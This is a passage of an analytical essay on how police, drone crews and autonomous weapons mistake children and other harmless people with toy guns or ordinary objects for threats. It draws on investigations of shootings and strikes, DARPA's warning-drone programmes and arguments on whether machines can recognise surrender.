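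A drone could improve on a wall camera, because its pilot can fly round a person and see the object from the other side. At Kenwood, the pilot of an unarmed drone would probably have seen the crisps within a minute. But if the drone carried pepper spray, a boy in camouflage with something at his shoulder would be in real danger of being sprayed, because the pilot doesn't know the school and takes off expecting a gunman. He would suffer much less than if an officer shot him, but pilots might spray children more often than officers would shoot them, because people need less certainty to take a milder action.

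## Investigations of police shootings and drone strikes

Nobody fired at the boys outside Kenwood High School or at the boy with the clarinet. In other cases police officers and drone crews did fire, and investigators later tried to establish what the officers and crews had seen, what they had inferred from it and what they had expected beforehand. *Losing Humanity* assumes that a human soldier would recognise the children's game, and the investigators' findings can be used to test that assumption.

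### Tamir Rice

Tamir Rice, aged 12, spent most of 22 November 2014 at a recreation centre in Cleveland, Ohio. People there often saw him playing with a black airsoft pistol, which he sometimes pointed at others. The US Justice Department, which closed its investigation in 2020, described the pistol as virtually indistinguishable by eye from a real .45 Colt.

At about 3:11 p.m. someone rang 911 to report that a "guy with a pistol" was pointing it at people in the playground. The caller said the person was "probably a juvenile" and the gun was "probably fake", but also said the scene was very frightening. The dispatcher told the police that a Black male on the swing kept pulling a gun out of his trousers and pointing it at people, but left out both of the caller's doubts. The two officers who responded, Timothy Loehmann and Frank Garmback, therefore expected a grown man with a real gun, presumably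 among children.

When they arrived, Tamir was alone at a picnic table under a gazebo. Garmback braked, but the car slid about 40 feet on the wet ground and stopped close to him. Loehmann got out while it was still moving and fired two shots less than two seconds after opening his door. One hit Tamir in the abdomen and killed him.

In those two seconds Loehmann could see someone five feet seven inches tall and weighing 195 pounds, whose arms were moving. Both officers said the boy was reaching for his gun. The security video does not establish whether he was, because it is grainy and silent, captures about two frames a second and does not show his hands. Four experts hired by the county prosecutor's office judged the shooting reasonable, and three hired by the family judged it unreasonable. The Justice Department found that it could not disprove the officers' account beyond reasonable doubt,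 or prove that Loehmann had knowingly done wrong. That finding does not address whether the police handled the call well.

Tamir might have lived if the officers had known how he had spent the day, since the people at the centre had watched him play with the pistol for hours. A closer look at the pistol would probably not have saved him. The officers arrived after the game had stopped, and the dispatcher had not passed on the caller's doubts. The case is therefore poor evidence that people cannot recognise play. It does show that the story of the mother and her children depends on the soldier being present during the game.

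The officers also had so little time partly because of how they approached. If they had stopped further away and taken cover, they could have shouted and waited for an answer. Because they drove to within a few feet of a person Loehmann believed to be armed, they had few alternatives left.

### A caretaker who explained

On 18 July 2016, a police officer in North Miami, Florida, shot Charles Kinsey after Kinsey had explained the situation to the police. The fullest account of the facts is Judge Scales's (2022) appeal court opinion in *Jonathan Matthew Aledda v. The State of Florida*. Kinsey was the caretaker of Arnaldo Rios-Soto, a man with severe developmental disabilities who had run from his group home with a silver toy truck and sat down in a road junction. Kinsey followed him and directed traffic around him. Thirteen officers responded to a report of a man with a gun.

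Kinsey raised his hands and told the first officers the object was a toy. Officers who arrived later saw the two men from different distances and angles. Jonathan Aledda, who had trained for hostage rescues, took up a position with a rifle 152 feet away. The nearest officer told him the object looked like a gun but said he was not certain. A commander said over the radio that Rios-Soto seemed to be loading it. Aledda decided that Rios-Soto was holding Kinsey hostage.

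Aledda radioed that he had a clear shot and asked whether to fire, but nobody answered. Another officer then said over the radio that the object did not appear to be a gun, but Aledda apparently did not hear. When Rios-Soto swung the truck towards Kinsey, Aledda fired three times, missing Rios-Soto and hitting Kinsey in the hip.

Aledda, armed with a rifle, could see a man rocking back and forth with a shiny object and another man, Kinsey, on the ground beside him. He mistook the object for a gun and inferred that Kinsey was a hostage. Kinsey's raised hands then no longer counted against that inference, because a hostage might well raise his hands too. Much like the mother, Kinsey knew the truth and said so, but his words did not determine what Aledda believed.

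The case also provides some evidence in favour of human judgement. Nine of the ten officers at the scene did not fire, and several later testified that they were shocked that Aledda had. A jury convicted him of culpable negligence, a misdemeanour, but the appeal court reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had excluded testimony about Aledda's training.

In Stockholm two years later, the police's own search led them to expect a dangerous man. The Local's *Three police officers to be charged over fatal shooting of disabled man* (2019) reports that officers were looking for a known violent criminal when Eric Torell came into a courtyard and pointed a toy gun at one of them. Torell was 20 and had Down's syndrome and autism. His mother said his mental level was like that of a typical three-year-old. Reuters' *Swedish court clears three policemen of killing man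 with Down's syndrome* (2019) says that he had slipped out of the house at night to play. The officers fired 25 shots, three of which hit him.

A court acquitted the officers, finding that two of them had acted in "an imagined emergency situation", according to the Associated Press (2019). Torell was playing, like the children in the toy-gun scene, but he had an adult's body. A machine that lowered its estimate of danger for anyone who looked like a child would not have lowered it for him, and perhaps not for Tamir Rice, who was the size of a man.

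### How many people die holding replicas

CBS News' *How replica guns are getting Americans killed* has the best recent count. It used The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings and its own review, and found that US police killed at least 320 people holding replica guns between 2014 and about autumn 2024, or roughly 30 a year. Nineteen of the dead were minors.

Other counts from the same database give similar totals. The Washington Post itself reported 43 deaths in 2015 and 43 in 2016. Ebrahimji's *Police fatally shot a New York teen holding a pellet gun* reports that the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, counted 305 from 2015 to 2023. Caplin News found 263 between January 2015 and the start of March 2022, just under 4% of all deaths in the database.

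The counts of children agree less well. Caplin News reports that all but five of its 263 dead were adults, and nearly two-thirds were in their thirties or older. CBS News lists 57 more deaths and 14 more minors. If both counts were right, about a quarter of the additional dead would be minors, compared with about one in 50 in Caplin's count. It seems likelier that the two outlets used different records or definitions. In both counts, most of the people who died this way were adults, and Tamir Rice was an exception.

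In every case the weapon was less deadly than it looked, but some of the people holding one were committing a robbery or threatening someone, so these figures don't count only harmless people whom police mistook for dangerous ones. CBS News's examples include a 17-year-old whom police killed during an alleged home robbery. According to The Washington Post's *Fatal Force database README*, the database's "replica" category, formerly called "toy", also covers pellet guns that can injure people.

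The database also omits everyone who survived. *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024) found that Black people were overrepresented among people shot by police, but had 35% lower odds of dying when shot. A count of deaths alone therefore understates the racial difference in who gets shot. A 2003 federal review, *Information Generally Not Available on Toy Gun Issues*, found so few toy-gun incidents in government databases that it raised doubts about whether they, too, were incomplete.

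### Orange tips and bright colours

Since 1989 federal law has required toy guns sold in the United States to carry a marking, such as an orange plug in the muzzle, an orange band round the barrel, bright colours all over or a transparent body. Congress also asked for a test of whether the markings worked.

*Test of the Visibility of Toy and Replica Handgun Markings* (Carlson and Finn, 1989) describes an experiment in a mock town at the FBI Academy in Virginia. An actor walked out of an alley, turned towards a police officer, raised a handgun and aimed, all in about two seconds. The officers held a revolver that could not fire and were told to pull the trigger if they felt in danger. The results cover 86 officers and 687 encounters.

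| What the actor held | Officers fired |
|---|---|
| Exact replica of a pistol, unmarked | 98% |
| The same replica with an orange plug | 96% |
| Water pistol with an orange band | 77% |
| Mostly white water pistol | 59% |
| Orange and purple water pistol | 56% |
| Transparent green water pistol | 33% |

The orange plug made almost no difference. Colouring the whole toy helped more, although officers still fired at the transparent green pistol in a third of the encounters. They fired at it 15% of the time at 15 feet and 45% of the time at 30 feet.

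Colour may not explain all of that improvement, because the testers put the plug on an exact replica and the other markings on water pistols, and the green pistol had a different shape from the rest. The percentages are also too high to apply to the street, because the actors were all adult men who aimed at the officer, and the officers were not allowed to take cover. The design was sensible for ranking the markings, which was Carlson and Finn's aim.

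About 40% of the officers fired at every pistol they saw, whatever its colour. Some explained afterwards that they had been watching what the man did, and that he had ignored an order not to move. If an officer judges by behaviour, marking a toy gun will not protect a child whose game is to aim it at people.

William Fitzpatrick, a district attorney in New York State, told Spectrum News 1 (2025) about an FBI study from the late 1990s in which recruits shot people holding guns with visible orange tips about 95% of the time. He was probably remembering this test, which was a decade older and used mostly state and local police.

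Nobody seems to have compared shootings before and after the law in a way that would show whether the markings saved lives. There are good reasons to doubt they saved many. Owners can pull off an orange tip or paint over it. The federal rule also exempts traditional BB, pellet and paintball guns, and Americans bought more than 12 million BB and pellet guns in 2023. Some of these are licensed copies of real pistols, with the same weight and the maker's name on the side.

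Nyah Mway, 13, had one of the exempt guns when police stopped him in Utica, New York, on the night of 28 June 2024. The *Report on the Investigation into the Death of Nyah Mway* (2025), from the New York Attorney General's office, states that he and a friend fitted the description of two people who had reportedly committed a robbery the night before. He ran, and apparently pointed a black pellet gun at the officers behind him. One officer tackled him, and another shot him as he lay on the ground. The office concluded that a prosecutor could not disprove the officer's claim that the shooting was justified.

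New York requires the whole toy to look different from a real gun, which is stricter than the federal rule. Spectrum News 1 bought several guns there that Fitzpatrick judged illegal, including an all-black air gun from a large chain. The attorney general had threatened shops with fines of up to $1,000 per gun, but records showed that no shop had paid a fine.

When California considered requiring pellet guns to be brightly coloured or transparent in 2014, the National Rifle Association objected that some real guns were now colourful too. The gun lobby had its own reasons to object, but the argument is partly sound. A bright colour is good evidence that a gun is a toy only while real guns rarely have it, and if officers or software were required to ignore orange guns, attackers would have a reason to paint theirs orange.

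### Uruzgan, 2010: how two children became one adolescent

Police officers often fear for their lives and have only seconds to decide whether to shoot. If haste and fear fully explained their mistakes, drone crews should seldom make similar ones, because they can have hours to decide and are in no danger.

On 21 February 2010, American aircraft attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. A Special Forces team was searching the village of Khod that morning, and its commander believed insurgents were on their way to attack it.

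A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Its crew sat at an air force base in Nevada, and analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages. The pilot radioed information to an air controller with the troops, and the controller told the commander. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs these messages from the file of Major General Timothy McHale's military inquiry.

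At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The camera operator did not believe it, saying, "I don't think they have kids out at this hour." The pilot was annoyed that the screeners had not written "possible child". He then told the air controller that there were "two possible children".

About two hours later the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The crew settled on "early teens" without asking the screeners, who agreed and then revised their report. The pilot then told the controller there was only one adolescent. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. He later told the inquiry that he might count a boy of 13 as a "military-age male", the label the crew had been using for the passengers.

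People were much less careful with reports of weapons. The screeners and crew had seen what they called a possible rifle, but at 5:36 a headquarters in Kandahar logged a report that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons.

The commander's request for helicopters changed in a similar way. He asked for them as a precaution, using a label that meant his troops might soon come under attack. The helicopter crews received the request as a call from troops already in a fight, and one pilot thought the team was "about to get rolled". The patrol officers at Kenwood High School likewise received a report that had started out doubtful and become firm.

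Much of what the crew treated as evidence did little to distinguish Taliban fighters from civilians. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the camera operator took it as a sign of the Taliban, but devout villagers also pray at dawn, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. When the crew could not see weapons, they supposed that the men had hidden them under their clothes or left them in the vehicles. But if seeing a rifle is evidence that a man is an attacker, not seeing one must be at least some evidence that he isn't.

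The vehicles' route was also interpreted as hostile. While they drove towards Khod, they seemed to be approaching to attack. After two jets flew over, the vehicles turned west, away from the village, and the crew and the controller wondered whether they were circling round to attack from the side. The screeners wrote that the vehicles were too far away for that and seemed to be leaving, but the crew never passed this on. When the inquiry asked the controller whether the people in the vehicles could have done anything to prevent the attack on them, he replied, "travelled north".

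The pilot told the inquiry that treating the turn as a possible attack had been "the most conservative call". This surprised one investigator, who took a conservative call to mean not firing. The pilot was thinking of the harm from missing a real attack, while the investigator was thinking of the harm from a false alarm. The crew were safe themselves, but this did not make them more patient, because they were worried about the soldiers at Khod.

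The screeners saw the children but reported no women, although women were among the passengers and had got out of the vehicles at the prayer stop. A better camera or a child detector would only have given the crew the same warning about children that they had already received and played down.

McHale's inquiry concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. It also faulted the command posts for not properly analysing the situation or giving the commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. Four officers received reprimands and two junior officers milder admonishments.

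Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, instead blames the military personnel's preoccupation with the law of war. He argues that they looked mainly for facts that would make the vehicles a lawful target, such as men of military age and movements that suggested hostile intent. A machine that applies legal rules as a checklist can fail in the same way, by searching for evidence that each condition for an attack is met but never for evidence that the people are families travelling together.

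### Kabul, 2021: a day of errands

On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in a courtyard in Kabul. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, names them as Zemari Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin Naser and five other children, the youngest aged two. Seven of the ten were under 18.

Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. The New York Times reconstructed his last day and found that he had driven colleagues around the city in a white Toyota and filled containers with water to take home. The military had received intelligence about an attack involving a white Toyota and suspected that the containers held explosives.

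Three days before the strike, an attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 Americans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the team directing the strike from Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours. The team saw the car, the stops and the loading more or less correctly. Each was ordinary by itself, but the team interpreted them together as part of the attack it expected. Watching for longer did not help, because eight hours of errands gave the team more ordinary actions to misinterpret.

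Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, for his inquiry into the Kabul strike. His full report is classified, but a public fact sheet, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), summarises it. Said found no violation of law. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that he blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, together with "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

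CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the video also showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. Nobody noticed the child at the time. Software might have helped here, unlike in Uruzgan. A program that checked every frame for children would have kept scanning the whole courtyard, even while tracking a car. It would still have needed a clear enough view, and someone willing to stop the strike because of its alert.

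### Two strikes on boys in Gaza

On 16 July 2014, during the war between Israel and Hamas, Israeli missiles killed four boys of the Bakr family on a beach in Gaza City. The oldest was 11. Israel's military advocate general closed a criminal investigation the following year. According to his office, surveillance aircraft had detected figures running into a Hamas naval compound that Israel had bombed the day before, and the attackers took them for fighters preparing an operation and never identified them as children.

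Foreign journalists saw the second strike from a nearby hotel, and some shouted that the targets were only children. They saw the scene from the side, where height and build are easier to judge than from overhead. They also had no intelligence report about who used the compound. The attackers saw several people running and inferred the rest from what they believed about the place.

In 2018 The Intercept, a news site, obtained a confidential Israeli report on the case. The site wrote that drones had fired the missiles, and that after the first one killed a boy, the operators asked how far along the beach they could pursue the others. They fired again within a minute, without having received an answer. By then the survivors were running away, as frightened children do and fighters under attack might.

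In late November 2025, during a ceasefire, an Israeli drone strike near Khan Younis killed two brothers of primary-school age, Fadi and Juma Abu Assi. Their family said the boys had gone to gather firewood for their disabled father. The Israeli military said its forces had identified two suspects who crossed the "yellow line" marking the area under Israeli control, acted suspiciously and approached the troops, posing an immediate threat.

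The two accounts may describe the same movements. Children looking for wood bend down, pick things up and wander, which could look suspicious from the air. Without the video or an independent inquiry, nobody outside the military can tell whether the drone's operators could have seen how small the suspects were. The line itself may have strongly influenced the operators' judgment. If soldiers expect anyone who crosses it to be an enemy, a child who does not know where it runs is in great danger.

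### Counting the causes of civilian casualties

Larry Lewis, an analyst who has studied civilian casualties for the US military and the research organisation CNA, argues that armed forces pay too little attention to mistaken identity. Before a strike, planners estimate how many bystanders it might hit. That estimate leaves out people whom the attackers have mistaken for the target, so it does nothing to protect them. In Lewis's analyses of American operations in Afghanistan, misidentification accounted for roughly half of the incidents that harmed civilians.

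He also examined classified records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. The two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, and the records cover only one year. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers make fewer mistakes when they are safe and have time to watch.

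The share of casualties attributed to misidentification depends heavily on who investigates. Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's assessments of civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and visited many of the sites. The Pentagon cited misidentification in about 4% of the cases it accepted. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

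We would expect this gap if the people who misidentified a target also write the first report. A day after the Uruzgan attack, ISAF Joint Command's *Strike under investigation in Uruzgan* (2010) still described the people in the vehicles as "suspected insurgents". Troops had gone to the site and found women and children, and an inquiry followed. If nobody visits the site, a misidentified man may remain recorded as a dead fighter.

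### Cases that leave no file

A person decided to fire in the police shootings, in the American strikes and, as far as is known, in Gaza. There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon misreading a civilian and attacking them. The best-known possible autonomous attack on people was in Libya. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a data link to an operator, against retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that the drones had selected anyone by themselves, and the targets it described were not civilians.

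The shorter record of mistakes by autonomous weapons is weak evidence that they are safe. Investigators can seldom tell from wreckage whether a drone was in its autonomous mode, and an army that knows has little reason to say so publicly. The record of mistaken shootings by people is longer mainly because people have been shooting for longer, and because police shootings in particular leave witnesses, video and court cases.

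The record of human judgement also overrepresents failures. Investigators examined the shooting of Tamir Rice and the strike on the vehicles in Uruzgan because people died. An officer who recognises a toy and drives on has nothing to report, and neither does a drone crew that watches a family and moves on. Colonel Sullivan's decision to spare the men doing push-ups is known because he told a journalist about it. The investigations can therefore show how people make mistakes, but they cannot be used to calculate how often.

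*Toy Guns* (1990) reports a survey of American police departments about encounters with imitation guns between January 1985 and September 1989. In 186 departments, officers had used force in 252 cases because they believed that an imitation gun was real. In 1,128 incidents, they had warned or threatened to use force. If no incident appears in both figures, officers stopped at a warning or a threat in about four-fifths of these incidents.

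The departments were reporting on their own officers, and some of the people in those incidents were robbers, who may have dropped the gun when told to. The survey does not show how many officers held back because they recognised a toy and how many because the other person obeyed. But a warning gave the officer and the other person a few more seconds than Loehmann's arrival beside the gazebo allowed.

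## Machines that challenge people, wait or accept surrender

When a police officer shouts at someone to drop a gun, the officer gains a few seconds and new evidence from how the person responds. Once a boy has put his pistol on the ground and stepped away from it, it hardly matters whether the pistol is plastic or steel. A camera that only watches can't prompt him to do this, and it can't tell a perfect replica from a real gun by appearance.

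### Drones that give warnings

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, set out to have machines provoke such responses. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes a programme of the same name (URSA), in which robots and drones were to find and identify hostile people in a city before American troops came into contact with them. Soldiers would supervise the machines and decide whether to escalate.

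Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed the programme, compared it to a traffic checkpoint in an interview in FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019). Soldiers have about 15 seconds to work out whether a van approaching at 55 miles an hour is full of explosives or children. The van looks the same either way, so they put out a stop sign, and if the driver ignores it they send up a flare or fire warning shots. Root called the sign a "probe". He said a driver who misses one sign may be harmless, but at some point the soldiers decide that he has "failed a number of tests".

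GCN (2018) printed DARPA's own example of how URSA would work:

1. A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual pedestrian routes.
2. A drone plays a warning through a loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building.
3. Someone comes out of a door at the other end. The system confirms that it is the same person and sends a second drone.
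4. The person is again heading for a restricted area. The drone sets off a flash-bang, a non-lethal device that makes a loud noise and a bright light, at a safe distance to get his attention, and gives a sterner warning.
5. A third drone flies directly in front of him and shines a harmless laser dot on him. He keeps walking at the same pace in the same direction.
6. The system alerts the human supervisor and summarises what it did and how the person responded.

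The example ends without revealing whether the man meant any harm. He may even have been obeying at first, since Root suggested that a drone might advise people to go to the nearest building. He probably noticed the second warning because of the flash-bang, but he may not have understood it, or he may live on the other side of the restricted area.

Ignoring a warning is weak evidence that someone is an attacker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 people who cross that junction is an attacker, and that attackers ignore a warning 80% of the time and harmless people 20% of the time. Three ignored warnings raise the probability of an attacker to about 6%, provided that each response is independent of the others. If the same people ignore every warning, for example because they don't speak the language, the second and third warnings add nothing and the probability stays at 0.4%,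 where it was after the first. Switching from a voice to a flash to a light helps with deafness and noise, which Root had considered, but not with a man who speaks only Pashto.

Root contradicted himself on what a failed test means. He told FCW that once non-combatants had been given every chance to leave, anyone remaining "would then have hostile intent". Moments later he said, correctly, that a person who stayed outside might have a very good reason and need not be hostile, though this is much harder to program than his first rule.

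He also said that the machines would never do this on their own. According to Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), they would act more independently while suspicion was low and involve a person more closely as it rose. In DARPA's example, however, the supervisor gets the alert only after three drones and a flash-bang, and so has to judge a man whom the machines may already have terrified.

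DARPA gave four companies contracts together worth $22.6 million and planned tests for the 2021 fiscal year, but it does not appear to have published any results. Root said in 2019 that he was "not convinced that it's going to work". The programme relied on software to recognise human behaviour in images. In *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, its ethics advisers Daniels and Williams (2020) noted a lack of research on how reliably software does this for certain kinds of behaviour. They also argued that a system unsure of someone's status would have to consult a person before doing anything that might cause disproportionate harm, and that designers would have to allow enough time for an answer.

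### A child in front of the drone

If one of the mother's children were standing at that junction with a toy rifle, he might freeze when the loudspeaker came on. He would be obeying if the drone had ordered him to stop, but disobeying if it had ordered him to go indoors. The machine cannot interpret his stillness without evidence that he understood the message, and a frightened six-year-old may not understand it even in his own language.

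A person challenged by a drone might run. *Human-Centric Aware UAV Trajectory Planning*, a study of search-and-rescue drones, found that people were more likely to run from a drone the faster it approached, and less likely to run from one shaped like a dog. Whether someone runs therefore depends partly on how frightening the drone is, and a system that treats running as a sign of guilt will judge more people guilty when its drones approach faster.

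Or he might aim the toy at the drone, which is a tempting target for a child playing soldiers. Pointing a gun is also the clearest hostile response a machine could record, so the probe would make the evidence against him worse. A robot with nobody to protect does not have to respond, but a record that the boy took aim at a drone would look bad to a soldier who read it a minute later.

Adults can respond badly too. Root had learned that angry suspects in interrogations are often the innocent ones, because they are furious at being involved. He said somebody having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone that confronted him, and that the programme "could absolutely make the situation worse".

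DARPA later looked for gentler probes. Route Fifty (2020) describes a follow-on programme, Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED), for situations such as a man sitting near a base who may be watching it or waiting for a bus. A robotic vehicle could park in front of him and block his view. Moving to see the base again would count against him, and staying seated would count in his favour. This probe needs no shared language and frightens people less than a flash-bang, but a man waiting for a bus might also move, to see down the road.

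NEED's planned tests were well designed. DARPA wanted to compare the probes with the judgement of people who had no help, or only the help of software that watched passively, rather than set an arbitrary accuracy target. The argument between Heller and Human Rights Watch lacks that comparison. DARPA did not expect the probes to outperform people easily. The Sociable quotes DARPA's statement that human inference, despite its bias and poor memory, "remains our most reliable method" of telling who may be a threat.

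### The sentry gun that asks for a code

South Korea tried a blunter challenge on its border with the North, using the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry robot with cameras and guns that Samsung developed with Korea University. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* states that the robot treats anyone entering the demilitarized zone as an enemy by default, then tries to identify the person through voice recognition and an access code.

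This reverses Article 50's presumption of civilian status, which is less absurd in a strip of land that almost nobody is allowed to enter than it would be in a street. But a code only identifies who has permission to be there, and many people without permission are harmless. A lost child, a farmer and a North Korean soldier trying to defect would all fail the test, just as an infiltrator would.

Most public information about the robot's abilities comes from its makers. Sales literature quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* calls the system "unparalleled for quick response". Gizmodo's *Robotic Sentry Shoots and Laughs at You* describes a demonstration in which the gun kept up well with its targets, though most of them seemed to be walking. The robot also has a speaker that calls on intruders to surrender. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reports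 that the robot's software distinguishes people from animals and objects, which is much easier than distinguishing an attacker from someone who has given up.

The closest thing to evidence on surrender is a 2007 photograph, published by Human Rights Watch (2012), of the robot in a test with a "surrendering enemy soldier". The caption does not give the result. Even a perfect score with a cooperative actor would be weak evidence of how the robot would respond to a wounded man who can raise only one arm, or a child who raises both with a toy still in his hand.

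Accounts also differ on who controls the gun. Alexander Velez-Green, of the Center for a New American Security, describes a robot that can identify and destroy targets autonomously. Leveringhaus and Giacca, in *Robo-Wars*, write that human operators control it, although it could in principle work without them. When South Korea stationed one in the zone for a trial in 2010, operators controlled its weapons from a remote command centre, according to Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill*. If the robots have always worked this way, a person watching a screen decides whether an intruder has surrendered.

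### Sparrow on surrender

Surrender ought to be easier to recognise than play, because the person surrendering wants the other side to understand. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, explains why a machine might still misread it. The title alludes to the film *RoboCop*, in which a robot orders a man to drop his gun and shoots him after he has dropped it.

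Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Sparrow grants for the sake of argument that machines can find enemy soldiers. He suggests they might do this by marking every body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But that rule would also mark a soldier walking out with his rifle held above his head, and perhaps a child with a metal replica. To recognise surrender, a machine must also detect what people are doing.

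In 2015 Sparrow expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for machines for perhaps several decades. Software that marks elbows and wrists has since made raised hands much easier to detect. His other reason, that the signals vary between armies and types of unit, has held up better. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Sparrow finds three intentions behind all these signals. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent or unreasonable.

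A child playing soldiers is not fighting, so he has no reason to surrender, and he may not know that anyone is watching. A machine that held fire only for people who surrendered could therefore shoot him even if it recognised every surrender correctly.

Soldiers may also pretend to surrender. Doing so in order to attack is a form of perfidy, which the law of war forbids. Sparrow points out that a machine unable to detect false surrenders would be easy to exploit, because soldiers could raise their hands whenever it came near and resume fighting when it left. The operator fooled Briggs's gullible robot in much the same way. A machine that no longer accepted every surrender after one such trick would have to judge whether the next one was sincere, which Sparrow considers much harder than detecting raised hands.

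It would also be unclear what a surrender achieved if the machine could not take prisoners. Sparrow thinks soldiers who surrendered to it would be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time if no troops were near enough to collect them. Their enemies might then start to suspect every surrender to a machine.

He considers several remedies. A human controller could approve each attack, but this requires a working radio link and enough time. Soldiers could carry electronic surrender beacons, but militias would be unlikely to have them, and children would have none. He prefers to confine such weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises, such as combat between tanks, at sea or in the air. Children are also unlikely to be present in those settings.

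Sparrow accepts that a weapon need not always be able to recognise surrender. A torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and if the target ship was legitimate at launch but surrenders in that time, he considers its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime. He extends this reasoning to autonomous weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after a person has looked at the possible targets. A weapon on a "long leash" searches a wide area for a long time, and no person checks whether the particular target has surrendered. He finds using such a weapon much harder to defend, because a soldier may owe precautions to each individual he might kill, and because it comes close to ordering that there be no survivors.

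The distinction is useful for the toy-gun case, but tight control over a weapon is only as good as the observation that precedes it. The crew over Uruzgan watched the vehicles for more than three hours, and a shorter interval before the strike would not have corrected their mistaken beliefs about the passengers.

### Surrendering to a machine in Ukraine

The German news site news.de reports in *Nächste Demütigung für Wladimir Putin* that Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones and that Kyiv deliberately uses drones to break Russian morale. Ukraine also uses ground robots. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that they carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, and that most of the interest is in supply and evacuation as well as combat.

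The largest recent case is from the autumn. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Kyiv's claim that its forces captured more than 250 Russians through an operation in the Donbas. In one assault, Ukrainian forces airdropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. Operators controlled them from command centres deep in Ukrainian-held territory. A Ukrainian video shows human soldiers guarding dozens of prisoners as they walk through a forest in single file. CNN could not verify the video or the claim.

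The robots helped to force the surrender, but there is no sign that software recognised it. People steered the machines and took the prisoners. Some of the prisoners said they had run out of food and been eating bark and grass, so hunger may have contributed as much as the robots did. The case shows that soldiers will surrender in an operation that relies heavily on machines, but it is not evidence that an autonomous weapon would have spared them.

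Sparrow objected that human control fails when the radio link does, and the Ukrainian operations depend on that link. These operations also solve his problem about prisoners only when soldiers are close enough to collect them. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack in which no soldiers were close enough. Russian drones defeated the robots, so there were no prisoners to collect. If a Russian had raised his hands, an operator might have seen him and held fire, but somebody would still have had to lead him away while exposed to the same drones.

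These soldiers were also unusually easy to understand. They knew that they were in a war, that the machine belonged to the enemy and that someone was probably watching through its camera, but a boy in a village may not know any of this.

### What a response can settle

Asking people what they are holding works best when the machine has mistaken a harmless object for a weapon. Taki Allen could have held up his crisps, and the boy at Lawton Chiles could have lowered his clarinet, within seconds of a calm question. A drone with a speaker and a human operator could have asked that question at little risk to anyone, even if the object had been a gun.

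When a gun could be a convincing toy, the machine should ask the person to put it down and walk away, not to explain it. A gunman can say "It's a toy" as easily as a child can, so the words are weak evidence from a stranger. A child who complies loses a moment of his game, while an attacker loses the use of that gun, though he may have another. The same reasoning counts against publishing a fixed series of tests. Once attackers know that going indoors after the first warning lowers suspicion, they will go indoors, and the response will no longer distinguish them from anyone else.

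Challenging people takes time. A checkpoint has 15 seconds to deal with a van, and there may be even less time to stop a gunman in a classroom. Challenges will also frighten many harmless people for every attacker they expose. Some of those people will run, and others will be unable to follow instructions. Arnaldo Rios-Soto, who was sitting in the road with his toy truck, did not put it down for thirteen police officers and might not have done so for a drone.

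The mother's case is even harder. Even if she heard and understood a machine's order to stop, given in her own language, she would probably keep running because her children are still holding the toy guns.
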